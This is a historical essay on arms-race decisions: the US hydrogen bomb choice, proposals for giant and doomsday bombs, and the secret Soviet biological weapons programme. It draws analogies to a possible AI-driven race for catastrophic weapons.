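Teller warned colleagues at Los Alamos that if the Soviet Union demonstrated a Super first, the American situation would be "hopeless". Ernest Lawrence, who directed the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, and his colleague Luis Alvarez told Senator Brien McMahon that the Soviets might already be ahead. They pointed out that the Soviet Union had a leading expert, the physicist Pyotr Kapitza. They added that it would struggle to match American production of ordinary atomic bombs, so it had every reason to try for the Super first.

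This was evidence that the Soviets had the ability and motive, but not that they were ahead. The Americans had just misjudged the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb by about three years, however, and nobody could safely offer another reassuring estimate. John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, told the staff that they knew too little about Soviet work to "assume any time scale" for it and should move as fast as they could. Manley soon came to oppose the Super, but others kept citing the same ignorance as a reason to hurry.

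Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, argued that the United States must be as completely armed as any possible enemy. He did not expect a "government of atheists" to give up the weapon on moral grounds, or to believe an American promise to do so. He added that breaking such a promise during a crisis might look like a statement of hostile intent.

McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent Truman a 5,000-word rebuttal of the scientists (*The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to President Truman*). He accused them of contradicting themselves, since they had no reason to single out the Super if it could do no more than existing bombs, and no reason to doubt its military value if it was a wholly new order of destruction. One large Super might destroy 1,000 square miles, which he calculated would otherwise take 143 atomic bombs. He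 saw no moral difference between using one Super and using 143 atomic bombs, and noted that a single night of conventional bombing in Tokyo had killed more people than the Hiroshima bomb.

The claims that the Super was militarily superfluous and that it was morally worse contradict each other less than they seem to. McMahon himself put the area of Moscow at about 120 square miles in his letter. A bomb that also burned the 880 square miles around the city would kill many more people without necessarily doing much more to win the war. McMahon's partial answer was that the surrounding area might contain air bases and factories, and that a bomber could miss by ten miles and still destroy its target.

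The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) argued in a short memorandum that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb and the United States not to, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from developing it. They also thought the bomb might deter war and would make better use of scarce materials. They said less about how they would use it. Their chairman, General Omar Bradley, had told the advisers that its main value was "psychological". Robert LeBaron, a Pentagon official, admitted that military analysts had not thought deeply about what it would add to existing bombs, but said new weapons always gave people ideas for using them.

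### Seven minutes in January

The commission split three to two against the Super. Its chairman, Lilienthal (1949), sent Truman the members' views in the memorandum *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. Even the two dissenters, Strauss and Gordon Dean, proposed a secret approach to Moscow about international control before going ahead. All five agreed that the Soviets could probably develop the bomb in about the same time as the Americans. Henry Smyth, the commission's physicist, argued for waiting on the practical ground that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to build at full speed.

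Truman asked Acheson, Lilienthal and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, for a joint recommendation. Before they had finished, the Joint Chiefs sent over a longer paper, which Truman thought "made a lot of sense". The secret was leaking into the newspapers, and McMahon passed on another member of Congress's threat to raise the matter publicly. On 31 January 1950 the three men recommended going ahead, at least as far as a test, though Lilienthal agreed reluctantly.

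The meeting with Truman lasted seven minutes. According to Bundy, whose account comes from Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and Truman said that in that case there was no choice. He did not read the supporting analysis.

In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said only that the commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Formally, the government had committed to finding out whether the bomb was possible and had left production for later. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a review of American strategy that Truman ordered the same day, quotes a warning that the feasibility work might prejudge the more fundamental decisions.

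That happened less than six weeks later, on 10 March, when Truman secretly ordered preparations for production, although nobody yet knew how to make the bomb. One reason for the order was the confession of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer doubted that Fuchs could have given away much about the Super, because there was little to give away. In July Truman (1950) asked Congress for another $260 million for the plants and facilities that the January order required.

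### From the order to a usable bomb

| Date | Event | Months after the order | Power compared with Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1950 | Truman's order | 0 | – |
| March 1951 | New approach by Teller and Stanislaw Ulam | 13 | – |
| November 1952 | "Mike", the first full American test | 33 | About 700 times |
| August 1953 | First Soviet test to use fusion | 42 | About 25 times |
| March 1954 | "Bravo", an American bomb that a plane could carry | 49 | About 1,000 times |
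| November 1955 | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb | 70 | About 100 times |

These comparisons take the Hiroshima bomb as 15 kilotons, equal to 15,000 tonnes of TNT. The Mike test yielded 10.4 megatons, or 10.4 million tonnes, according to America Comes Alive's *January 31, 1950, Truman announces support for hydrogen bomb*. The Bravo test yielded 15 megatons, nearly twice what its designers had predicted, and its fallout caused radiation sickness and one death among a Japanese fishing crew.

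The design Teller had in mind when Truman gave the order was a dead end. Calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam during 1950 made it look less and less workable, and by the autumn most of the General Advisory Committee doubted that the Super would work soon, if ever. Early in 1951 Ulam brought Teller an idea that led to a different approach, which the two men described in a secret report that March. Oppenheimer later called the new design "technically sweet".

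It took about 13 months to find the idea and another 20 to explode a device based on it. That device, Mike, was the size of a house. The United States took four years to get from the order to a weapon that a plane could deliver.

The participants disagreed about whether a bigger effort would have brought the breakthrough sooner. The physicist Hans Bethe wrote in 1952 that it came from accidents and Teller's inspiration, so extra staff would not have sped it up. Teller presented it as a natural result of earlier work, which implied that Los Alamos could have found it years sooner. Each had a reason for his view, since Teller was accusing Oppenheimer and his allies of delay and Bethe was defending them.

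If Teller was right, AI systems that could pursue many approaches at once might have cut the 13 months to very little. If Bethe was right, it is much harder to predict how much time they would have saved. In either case, people would still have had to build the device and take it to the Pacific.

### Was the decision irrational?

Some of the beliefs behind the decision were false. Lawrence, Alvarez and Strauss feared that the Soviets might be ahead, but Galison and Bernstein conclude from the 1955 test that the Americans had been leading. However, Truman asked his advisers only whether the Soviets could build the hydrogen bomb, and those who nodded were right.

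Private and institutional interests also favored building the bomb. The air force's status depended on big bombers and big bombs, Lawrence wanted a new reactor project, and Acheson was already under attack at home for "losing" China to the Communists. Bundy thought that no president could have escaped severe political damage after renouncing the Super and then seeing the Soviets test one. That risk would give a president a personal reason to build it even if the country could safely wait. But Truman also seems to have sincerely believed that the country needed the bomb, so his political interest doesn't show that he sacrificed the national interest.

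The decision fits the arms-race trap best. In terms of the earlier example, when the Joint Chiefs called a Soviet monopoly "intolerable", they were saying that the drop from 2 (both have the weapon) to 1 (only the rival has it) was enormous. The committee's majority thought the drop was small, because atomic bombs could still deter a Soviet Super. Fermi and Rabi were looking for a way to stay at 3 (neither has it). All of these people reasoned from much the same facts and disagreed mainly about how bad it would be to face a hydrogen bomb with only atomic ones.

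There is little evidence that American leaders tried to look reckless. Truman played the announcement down and banned officials from giving out further information, the opposite of what a leader would do to frighten an enemy by seeming mad. Dean suggested that a bomb able to destroy Moscow might deter the Soviets, but this was an argument for ordinary deterrence.

### The test ban that nobody proposed to Moscow

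Bundy thought Truman chose correctly between the two options his advisers gave him, racing ahead or unilaterally holding back, but that they had framed the question wrongly. The Fermi–Rabi proposal could have become a third option, a ban on hydrogen bomb tests. Both sides could have continued theoretical work, and the United States could have watched for Soviet tests with the methods that had detected the atomic test of August 1949. There is no sign that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to develop the idea, or that Acheson studied it.

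The public might have accepted an attempt to reach an agreement before building the bomb. A poll taken around the time of the announcement found 73 per cent in favour of trying to make the bomb and 18 per cent against. But respondents split almost evenly on whether to seek an agreement with Moscow first. By March, 68 per cent wanted to try for international control before going ahead, although most expected the attempt to fail.

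A second chance to prevent the hydrogen bomb came in 1952, when a State Department panel tried to stop the Mike test. Its members included Oppenheimer, the scientist Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles of the CIA, and Bundy was its secretary. The panel argued that neither country could develop a hydrogen bomb without testing, so an agreement not to test might still prevent the weapon. By then most advisers and military leaders wanted the bomb, and the panel found no support in Washington.

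Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that waiting would have been safe. He compared the tests on both sides and concluded that even if the United States had done nothing until the Soviet test of August 1953, it could have caught up in time, and its much larger stock of atomic bombs would have protected it in the meantime. The introduction to York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* describes the committee's opposition as basically correct. But York knew how quickly each programme had succeeded, while Truman's advisers in January 1950 could not rule out a Soviet breakthrough.

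The usual reply to this is that the Soviet Union was building the bomb anyway. When Bundy wrote, Soviet accounts didn't include the date of Stalin's decision to try, but they contained no hint of hesitation. Historians now know that a group of Soviet physicists, which Andrei Sakharov soon joined, began work on a hydrogen bomb in 1948, well before Truman's order. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and pressed on. After Truman's announcement, the Federation of American Scientists warned that if the United States made hydrogen bombs, the Russians would make them too. That was true, but it wrongly suggests that the Soviets were waiting for the Americans to begin.

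This history weakens the case for the committee majority's plan, which relied on the Soviets following an American example. It weakens the case for a test ban much less, because a ban would have required Stalin only to prefer a world where neither side had the bomb to one where both did, and to stop his programme short of testing. Sakharov's account makes that seem unlikely, but nobody ever proposed a ban to Stalin.

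McMahon raised a better objection to the ban. The United States would surely notice the blast from a full-sized Super, but by then the Soviets would have the weapon and the Americans might be years behind. If York was right about how fast the Americans could catch up, they could have accepted that risk, particularly if they continued their theoretical work. McMahon favoured a far more dangerous ultimatum, warning that the United States might attack if the Soviets tried to develop the Super. *The Manhattan Trap* describes much the same temptation in a race for superintelligence.

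### "The rival will build it anyway"

The argument that won in 1950 has three premises: the rival can build the weapon, it will do so whatever we decide, and we could not tolerate being without it. Truman asked about only the first. The Joint Chiefs had asserted the other two in a few lines, and the scientists' best arguments were against those two. According to Bundy, the General Advisory Committee's advice on technical matters had almost always been decisive. Eight of its nine members opposed the bomb, but their opposition made no difference once Truman had accepted that the Russians could build it.

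Leaders in the 60-Second War would find the first premise even easier to accept, because if both countries have AI that can design weapons, each can assume that the other can do anything it can. Secrecy would make the second premise hard to disprove. On this evidence, scientists who warn that a new weapon is monstrous would probably not stop a government that thinks its rival is close to having it.

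The third premise is weaker for a doomsday weapon than it was for the hydrogen bomb. Truman could expect the United States to survive if it used the bomb he ordered. The commission had told him that perhaps ten Supers might dangerously pollute the whole atmosphere, but just over two weeks later Strauss reported that new studies had raised the estimate to many hundreds. Truman never had to decide whether to match a Soviet weapon with one that would kill Americans even if only the United States used it.

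An agreement not to build a doomsday weapon such as an engineered disease would be harder to police than the pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed against building the hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb test is an enormous explosion, whereas a laboratory can study a pathogen without producing any signal that an aircraft over the Pacific could detect.

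## Cobalt bombs, doomsday machines and the 10,000-megaton bomb

On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman announced his decision on the hydrogen bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard told radio listeners that a country could turn such bombs into a weapon that would kill everyone on Earth. In 1954 Edward Teller's laboratory proposed a bomb of 10,000 megatons, and in 1960 the strategist Herman Kahn described a machine that would wipe out humanity automatically if anyone attacked its owner. As far as anyone knows, no state has built any of these. Teller was the only one of the three who wanted a government to back his idea, so his was the only one officials really had to decide on.

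### A warning on the radio

Szilard had helped persuade the American government to take up atomic energy in 1939. In *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950), the transcript of the broadcast, he complained that Truman had promised hydrogen bombs without telling the public what they were. He said ordinary hydrogen bombs would endanger all life only if countries exploded a very large number of them. But he warned that a country could alter its bombs to produce long-lived radioactive dust, which would circle the globe and settle everywhere. He gave radioactive cobalt as an example, and people came to call such a weapon a cobalt bomb.

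Harrison Brown, a chemist on the programme, asked whether any nation would kill everyone rather than accept defeat. Szilard didn't know, but he thought either side might threaten to, and that nobody would dare ignore the threat. In his example, reprinted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950), Russia is losing a ten-year war and warns the Americans that it will set off its bombs if they advance further. He thought the threat would make Russia "invincible".

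A government facing defeat has much more reason than most to want a doomsday weapon, but threatening to use one works best for defending a homeland. If both countries had such bombs, each could deter the other from invading, but neither could easily use them to win a disputed island such as Taiwan, because the other could make the same threat.

Szilard also expected the temptation to grow if hydrogen bombs proved too big to carry to enemy territory. A country could then explode them elsewhere and hope that the wind carried the radioactivity to its enemy. Nobody knew whether the wind would do so, and Szilard agreed with Brown that it would be easier to kill everyone than to kill only the people of one country, a problem that also applies to Martin's targeted diseases.

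David Lilienthal, who had just retired as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, attacked the broadcast three days later as the work of a "new cult of doom". He had opposed the hydrogen bomb, but he thought the scientists were spreading hopelessness and might be giving the Russians ideas. Szilard replied that Lilienthal had called the warning frightening without calling it false. He wrote that if a house was really on fire, he was against keeping it secret for fear of scaring the occupants.

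Other physicists doubted Szilard's claim. Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported that some reacted with "astonishment or distaste", because nobody knew how much prolonged radiation would kill a person, or even how a hydrogen bomb would work. In October, The Harvard Crimson (1950) reported that a physicist named Arnold had examined the claim and disagreed that such a bomb could wipe out humanity, at least for the time being.

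No country built a cobalt bomb, but this is weak evidence that governments refuse doomsday weapons when offered them, because Szilard was warning the public and nobody in this dispute was asking for one.

### Teller's bigger bangs

In July 1954, four months after the Bravo test, Teller told the General Advisory Committee about "the possibility of much bigger bangs". His laboratory at Livermore was working on two designs, Gnomon at 1,000 megatons and Sundial at 10,000. Sundial would have been about 670 times as powerful as Bravo. In *An unearthly spectacle* (2021), the historian Alex Wellerstein reconstructs the episode from archives, although most of Teller's testimony remains secret. He cites a 1963 study suggesting that a bomb of Sundial's size could start fires over an area 500 miles across, about the size of France.

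*In Search of a Bigger Boom* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes the committee's minutes on how members reacted after Teller left. One member, Whitman, was shocked and said that the bomb "would contaminate the earth". Another, Fisk, wondered how much of Livermore's effort was going into it. Isidor Rabi, who had called the hydrogen bomb evil in 1949 and now chaired the committee, dismissed the proposal as an "advertising stunt".

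Rabi had some reason to suspect this. Livermore's hydrogen bomb had just failed in the Pacific tests, and the Atomic Energy Commission had cancelled another design based on the same principle. Norris Bradbury, director of the rival laboratory at Los Alamos, had told the same meeting that the country hardly needed anything bigger than the 3-megaton bombs it could already make. Livermore had an obvious interest in a project that nobody else was offering. Wellerstein attributes the proposal more to Teller's ambition than to concern for security, but a scientist who had worked with Teller told him that Teller was serious, at least "until the next enthusiasm took over".

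Livermore kept working on Gnomon despite the committee's shock. It had produced at least 40 reports on the design by March 1955 and planned to test a prototype in 1956, but the test never took place. Wellerstein doesn't say why, and the government had blacked out nearly every word of the reports it released to him. So nobody without access to classified records can say whether officials rejected Gnomon on principle, ran into technical trouble or preferred to spend the money on something else.

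The air force's own interest is better documented. Early in 1958, a few months after Sputnik, its chief of staff asked for a study of bombs of 100 to 1,000 megatons. The air staff concluded that using a 1,000-megaton weapon might be "feasible but not desirable", because the radioactivity might spread beyond the enemy's borders and a test might be impractical. In April 1959 the Air Force Council postponed taking a position. The air force had not renounced the weapon, but its officers had recognised that the radioactivity might spread uncontrollably, the defect that makes a weapon a doomsday weapon, and had counted this against it.

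Very large bombs are also wasteful. By DuBridge's two-thirds rule, if a country divides a fixed amount of explosive energy equally among n bombs, the total area they can destroy is larger by a factor of

n × (1/n)^(2/3) = n^(1/3).

Ten bombs of 10 megatons can therefore destroy a little over twice the area that one bomb of 100 megatons can, and they are far easier to deliver. The rule does not hold at Sundial's size, where much of the blast would escape into space, making the giant bomb even more wasteful.

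Despite these arguments, Americans still wanted big bombs once the Soviet Union had one. In October 1961 the Soviets exploded the 50-megaton Tsar Bomba, the largest bomb ever tested. The White House said publicly that such weapons had no essential military value, but within the government, scientists at Livermore suggested reconsidering bombs of up to 1,000 megatons. A scientist at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, reported that the military would "feel good" with a few very large bombs in the stockpile, even though no known target justified them.

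In March 1963 Defence Secretary Robert McNamara formally requested the largest bomb a B-52 could carry. Later that year he told Congress that the United States had "no great interest" in such bombs. The administration now wanted a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and testing a very large bomb underground is impossible in practice, so the government had to choose between the bombs and the treaty. It chose the treaty, but for about a decade kept the equipment to resume high-yield tests if the Soviets broke the agreement.

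Wellerstein stresses that horror at the total destruction was not why either country gave up giant bombs. In 1960 the American stockpile held about 20,000 megatons, enough for two Sundials, spread over many thousands of smaller weapons. Officials rejected giant bombs as an inconvenient way to package that much explosive power, but they accepted the power itself. This is a discouraging precedent for a worse-than-nuclear weapon, because a government might refuse one monstrous device and still accumulate the same capacity in pieces that each look reasonable.

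### Kahn's machine

Herman Kahn, a physicist and nuclear strategist at RAND, invented his doomsday machine to make a point about deterrence. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he asked readers to imagine that $10 billion would buy a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Its owner would bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to sensors all over the United States. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, a computer would set it off. Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), which reprints part of the book, explains that Kahn was attacking the common view that nuclear war must be total and automatic by taking it to its logical conclusion.

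Kahn thought a good deterrent should have six qualities, which John Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, lists in a collection of highlights from his work. The machine does well on most of them:

| A deterrent should be | How the doomsday machine does |
|---|---|
| Frightening | Very well, since it would kill the attacker's whole population |
| Inexorable | Very well, since an attacker could neither destroy it first nor talk anyone out of using it |
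| Persuasive | Well, provided that the enemy knows about it |
| Cheap | Well at $10 billion, less well if it costs more |
| Unlikely to go off by accident | Well, unless the programmers make a mistake |
| Controllable | Very badly |

The doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which borrowed Kahn's idea, lacks the third quality. The Soviet leader has installed it but not yet announced it when a rogue American commander sends bombers to attack.

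Kahn accepted that the machine would make deterrence as likely to work as possible, and still called it "totally unsatisfactory". His reason was that one has to ask what happens if deterrence fails anyway. He discussed a system that made failure less likely but raised the possible deaths tenfold, to one or two billion. Suppose that ordinary deterrence has a probability p of failing, and that the war would then kill D people. The new system has a probability q of failing and would kill 10D. It reduces the expected number of deaths only if

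q × 10D < p × D, or q < p/10.

To use invented figures, if ordinary deterrence has a 10 per cent chance of failing over a generation, the new system's chance of failing must be below 1 per cent. Nobody could show in advance that it was that low. The calculation also understates the harm of a machine that kills everyone, because it includes only the deaths and ignores that nobody would be left to recover.

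Putting a person in charge does not solve the problem. Kahn thought that neither NATO nor the United States would spend billions to give "a few individuals" the power of life and death over the world, and possibly the Soviet Union wouldn't either. A human operator also weakens the machine as a deterrent. If a president has to press the button, an enemy may doubt that the president would kill every American in answer to an attack that killed some of them. Automatic firing removes the doubt, but it also removes any chance to stop after a false alarm. The machine can be fully credible or properly controlled, but hardly both. (The Soviet Union later faced a milder version of this choice when it built a system to order nuclear retaliation if its leaders were dead.)

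Kahn saw another difficulty in using the machine to deter lesser offences as well as nuclear attacks. The United States would publish a list of things the Soviets must never do, and program the computer to end the world if they did any of them. The Soviets would then rush to build their own machine and publish their own list. The first rule on each list would probably forbid the other side to have a doomsday machine, so the two lists could not both be obeyed. Even without such a list, Kahn noted, many people would see building the machine as the worst provocation short of an attack. A rival might well attack to prevent its completion.

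Almost all the officials with whom Kahn raised the idea of a doomsday machine were disgusted by it, though he had half expected some colonel to draw up a formal requirement for one. Quotewise's *Herman Kahn* quotes him as saying that the machine "just does not look professional to senior military officers", and looks even worse to senior civilians. Only some scientists and engineers liked it, because they cared only about making deterrence work. Kahn found their interest disquieting but expected the cost to stop them, since such a large project would have to pass a thorough review of its budget and purpose.

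### How much protection does the price give?

Much therefore depends on the price, which nobody knew. Kahn guessed, in a footnote quoted in *Doomsday on the Cheap* (Wellerstein, 2013), that a well-supported project begun in 1960 could produce a doomsday machine by 1970 for $10–100 billion. The lower figure is around $100 billion in today's money. According to Time, the physicist W. H. Clark thought the United States and the Soviet Union could already build bombs that came close to doomsday, and fairly cheaply. By contrast, Teller denied in 1982 that hydrogen bombs could kill everyone, as Daniel Ellsberg, Kahn's former colleague at RAND, recalls in an excerpt published by WTTW.

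Kahn returned to the question in 1965. He wrote that if anyone could make a doomsday machine from $10 worth of materials, the end of the world would be almost inevitable. If one cost tens of millions of dollars, the outlook would still be very dark. If one cost $10–100 billion, only the largest nations could afford it, and they would be unlikely to build it before a crisis and unable to improvise it during one.

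AI could weaken each of these safeguards. The automated economies in Martin's scenario could easily afford such a machine, and faster research would make it more realistic to improvise one in a crisis. Soviet scientists nearly improvised the Tsar Bomba, designing and building it in about four months during the Berlin crisis of 1961, though they had years of experience with hydrogen bombs and a huge casing left over from an abandoned project.

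Wellerstein worries more about biology, where the cost of reading a human genome fell from about $10 million to about $10,000 in four years. Making a weapon takes far more than reading a genome, and cheaper biology also helps people develop vaccines. But the example shows how quickly the price of something only governments could once afford can fall.

### Submarines make better deterrents

The economic case for a doomsday weapon depends not only on its cost but also on what else the same money could buy. Most of its deterrent value comes from the certainty of retaliation, and very little from the extra deaths. An attacker who sees an even chance of escaping retaliation may be willing to attack whether retaliation would kill 100 million people or a billion. If the chance of retaliation rises to 95 per cent, attacking looks like a terrible gamble in either case.

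A state can get that certainty from submarines and mobile missiles that are hard to find. Its leaders can then wait for confirmation that an attack is real, hit some targets and spare others, and stop if the enemy offers terms. Using these weapons doesn't automatically kill the state's own population, unless the high estimates of nuclear winter are right. Smaller warheads on such missiles became the core of the American arsenal in the years after the test ban. A government that already has a secure force and wants more deterrence should build another submarine before it considers a doomsday weapon.

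Kahn called the resulting arrangement, in which each side destroys the other, a "Homicide Pact". He noticed that officials much preferred it to the doomsday machine, because they would rather die by the enemy's weapons than by their own. He thought it was dangerous because people no longer found it bizarre.

The argument is weaker for a state that cannot afford hidden forces or cannot protect them. A doomsday weapon can stay at home, so its owner needs neither an ocean-going navy nor intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union was in a mild form of this position in 1961. It had hardly any long-range missiles in service, while the United States had many times more nuclear weapons, some of them based around the Soviet borders. Khrushchev wanted a 100-megaton bomb to hang over the capitalists "like a sword of Damocles". Domestic politics and the wish to look tough also influenced him, and the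 bomb was far from a doomsday weapon. Still, he turned to a spectacular threat when his ordinary forces looked inadequate, and his successors relied on missiles once they had enough.

Poverty alone seems an unlikely reason to build a doomsday machine. A country with Kahn's $10 billion to spend could also have bought many missiles, and it would have to hide the machine from enemies with every reason to destroy it. The machine would have to cost far less than a submarine fleet to be attractive. The great powers in the 60-Second War are also far from poor.

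They might, however, stop believing that their hidden forces work. A navy with ten submarines, each with a 90 per cent chance of surviving a first strike, can expect nine to survive. If better detection cuts that chance to 5 per cent, the navy needs 180 submarines to expect the same nine. Missile defences could then stop much of what the survivors fired. Adding submarines would no longer be the cheap way to deter an attack, and a weapon that can be set off on its owner's territory would have an advantage that it lacked in 1960.

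Even then, a government would have other choices. It could spread its missiles among more hiding places, prepare to launch them on warning of an attack, or make concessions. Kahn thought that most leaders would accept near-surrender or a large risk of surprise attack before they would buy a doomsday machine, but he was judging leaders who did not face that choice. He also thought that, apart from morality and disgust, the United States and the Soviet Union held back mainly because both were "status quo powers" with a great deal to lose. He worried about a rich and technically able state that was "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all". According to Wohlstetter, Kahn had China in mind. He thinks China turned out better than Kahn feared, though it may take bigger risks in the coming decades.

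Americans rejected doomsday weapons despite doubts about whether deterrence would hold. At about the same time, RAND's Albert Wohlstetter was warning that deterrence would be much harder to achieve in the 1960s than most people believed. But his solution was to protect the bombers and missiles better, which the government could do. Officials turned down Sundial's successors and laughed off Kahn's machine while ordinary deterrence either worked or looked repairable, so there is little evidence of how they would act if it were beyond repair.

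Kahn saw that one country's ordinary weapons could drive its rival to build a doomsday machine. He wrote that the West would not knowingly build a system that "inevitably forced the Soviets to build a Doomsday Machine in self-defense".

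## The Soviet biological weapons programme

American officials turned down giant bombs and doomsday machines largely because ordinary nuclear weapons were more useful. In the early 1970s the Soviet government could have given up biological weapons for the same reason. It already had thousands of nuclear warheads, and in April 1972 it signed a treaty banning biological weapons. Instead it secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme in history, which outlasted the Soviet Union itself. The programme, which Martin cites as a precedent, is the closest historical match for the "irrational" decision in the 60-Second War.

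Much of what outsiders know comes from a history of almost 900 pages by the researchers Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, published in 2012. They learned far more from interviews with former Soviet scientists and others than from declassified records, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Russia still keeps the programme's records secret, and most of the scientists who talked had worked in its civilian branch. Zilinskas points out in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* (2016) that even managers in that branch lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its decisions. Historians therefore know much less about the leadership's reasons for the programme than about what the Soviet Union built.

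### Origins

The programme began in 1928 with a secret decree. A typhus epidemic in Russia had caused 20 to 30 million cases between 1918 and 1922, about a tenth of them fatal. Yakov Fishman, the head of the army's chemical weapons agency, reported that biological warfare was feasible, and the Revolutionary Military Council ordered work on both attack and defence. The original decision was not a response to a rival's weapons. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, written testimony for the US Congress, Leitenberg (2014) notes that no other country then had such a programme and that neither Germany nor the United States was an enemy at the time.

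In 1937 the deputy director of the main institute unknowingly infected himself with plague and travelled to Moscow, where he infected two other people. All three died, and the Kremlin moved the institute to an island in a lake. Stalin's purges removed Fishman and many of the country's microbiologists, though the secret police put some of those imprisoned back to work in laboratories.

By the late 1960s the programme had stagnated. According to Zilinskas, some officials in the defence ministry thought that it had achieved little and that the country's growing nuclear forces made it unnecessary. American officials were reaching the same conclusion about their own programme.

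### Nixon's renunciation

President Nixon decided to give up the US biological arsenal after 25 years of work had made it effective, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird had asked for a review in 1969, and Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, ran it through the National Security Council. Diplomats, military officers, intelligence analysts and the president's science advisers contributed.

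Outside critics also had access to Kissinger. He happened to meet Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague, at an airport, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012). Meselson had earlier encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against developing biological weapons. The Nixon Foundation reports that the council overwhelmingly agreed that the United States did not need them, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep more of the programme than the others did. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced all biological weapons, and only defensive research continued.

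The reviewers were persuaded mainly by the argument that the weapons had little military use. Nixon said their consequences were "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable", which made it hard to plan a battle around them. The United States also did not need them for deterrence, because it could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Some advisers added that biological weapons cost much less than nuclear ones, so by perfecting them the United States was showing poorer countries how to threaten it.

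In 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff judged that a Soviet monopoly on the hydrogen bomb would be intolerable. In 1969, however, the US government decided that it could accept having no biological weapons even if the Soviet Union had them, so it could renounce them without first finding out whether the Soviet Union would do the same.

When Nixon renounced biological weapons, he did roughly what the majority of the General Advisory Committee had wanted Truman to do about the hydrogen bomb. His decision failed as an example to the Soviet Union, much as Sakharov thought American restraint would have failed with Stalin. But the committee's other argument, that the United States would be safe without the weapon, held up well. The Soviet Union expanded its biological arsenal for two decades without gaining any known advantage over the United States.

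### A treaty without inspectors

Britain, which had also given up its biological weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed it at first but dropped its opposition in 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union then negotiated the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention. Countries began signing it on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The British draft had also banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but the two superpowers removed both provisions.

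According to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971. The government had already decided to break a treaty that its diplomats were still finishing. Zilinskas describes a top-secret 1971 edict that gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Rimmington, 2022) dates the agency itself to 1974.

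Biopreparat looked like a civilian organisation for developing and making medicines, and some of its work really was civilian. Its secret work came under the 15th Directorate, the part of the General Staff in charge of biological weapons. The main aim was to apply genetic engineering, which Western biologists were only just inventing, to the diseases the Soviet military had been studying for decades.

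Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in the whole programme, across Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Rimmington, who draws on Russian state archives, estimates that Biopreparat alone employed more than 30,000 people at its height. Malet and Rogers, in *Biological Weapons and Security Dilemmas*, give 60,000, but their figure deserves less weight. They also write that the Soviet Union developed intercontinental missiles to carry biological weapons, but Leitenberg found no evidence that it had a biological warhead for them.

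The programme's budget is still secret, so the size of its staff is the best guide to its cost. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2004) quotes a 1991 estimate by the US Defense Intelligence Agency that Iraq's biological programme had cost $100–200 million. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people for nearly two decades, so it must have cost many times as much.

The results were slow to reach the armed forces. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 biological agents as weapons, but its stockpiles still held only genetically unmodified strains. It also kept at least seven or eight factories ready to begin mass production if a major war with the United States seemed to be coming. The Soviet Union did the research in advance but left most of the production for the crisis, so its approach mixed a peacetime arms race with a wartime crash programme.

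### Did Moscow think Washington was cheating?

Soviet officials had some reason to doubt Nixon's announcement. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a visit to former American weapons laboratories that the government was turning over to cancer research. The conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw the laboratories much as the army had left them, and Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. Many Soviet officials believed, or said they believed, that the Americans had moved the programme to universities and private companies. This suspicion was almost impossible to disprove, because any biology department could have been doing weapons work in secret.

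The United States had also fed the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to pass on the false message that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Garthoff (2000) asks in *Polyakov's Run*, one of the main published accounts, whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

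Leitenberg and Zilinskas have given different impressions of how much damage the deception did. Their 2012 book calls it "a horrendous mistake" and suggests it may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He based this on interviews with former Politburo staff, foreign ministry officials and senior weapons scientists. Both statements could be true, since false intelligence might have enlarged one part of a programme that the leaders wanted anyway. Leitenberg also notes that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, but papers written fifteen years after the decision are weak evidence about its causes.

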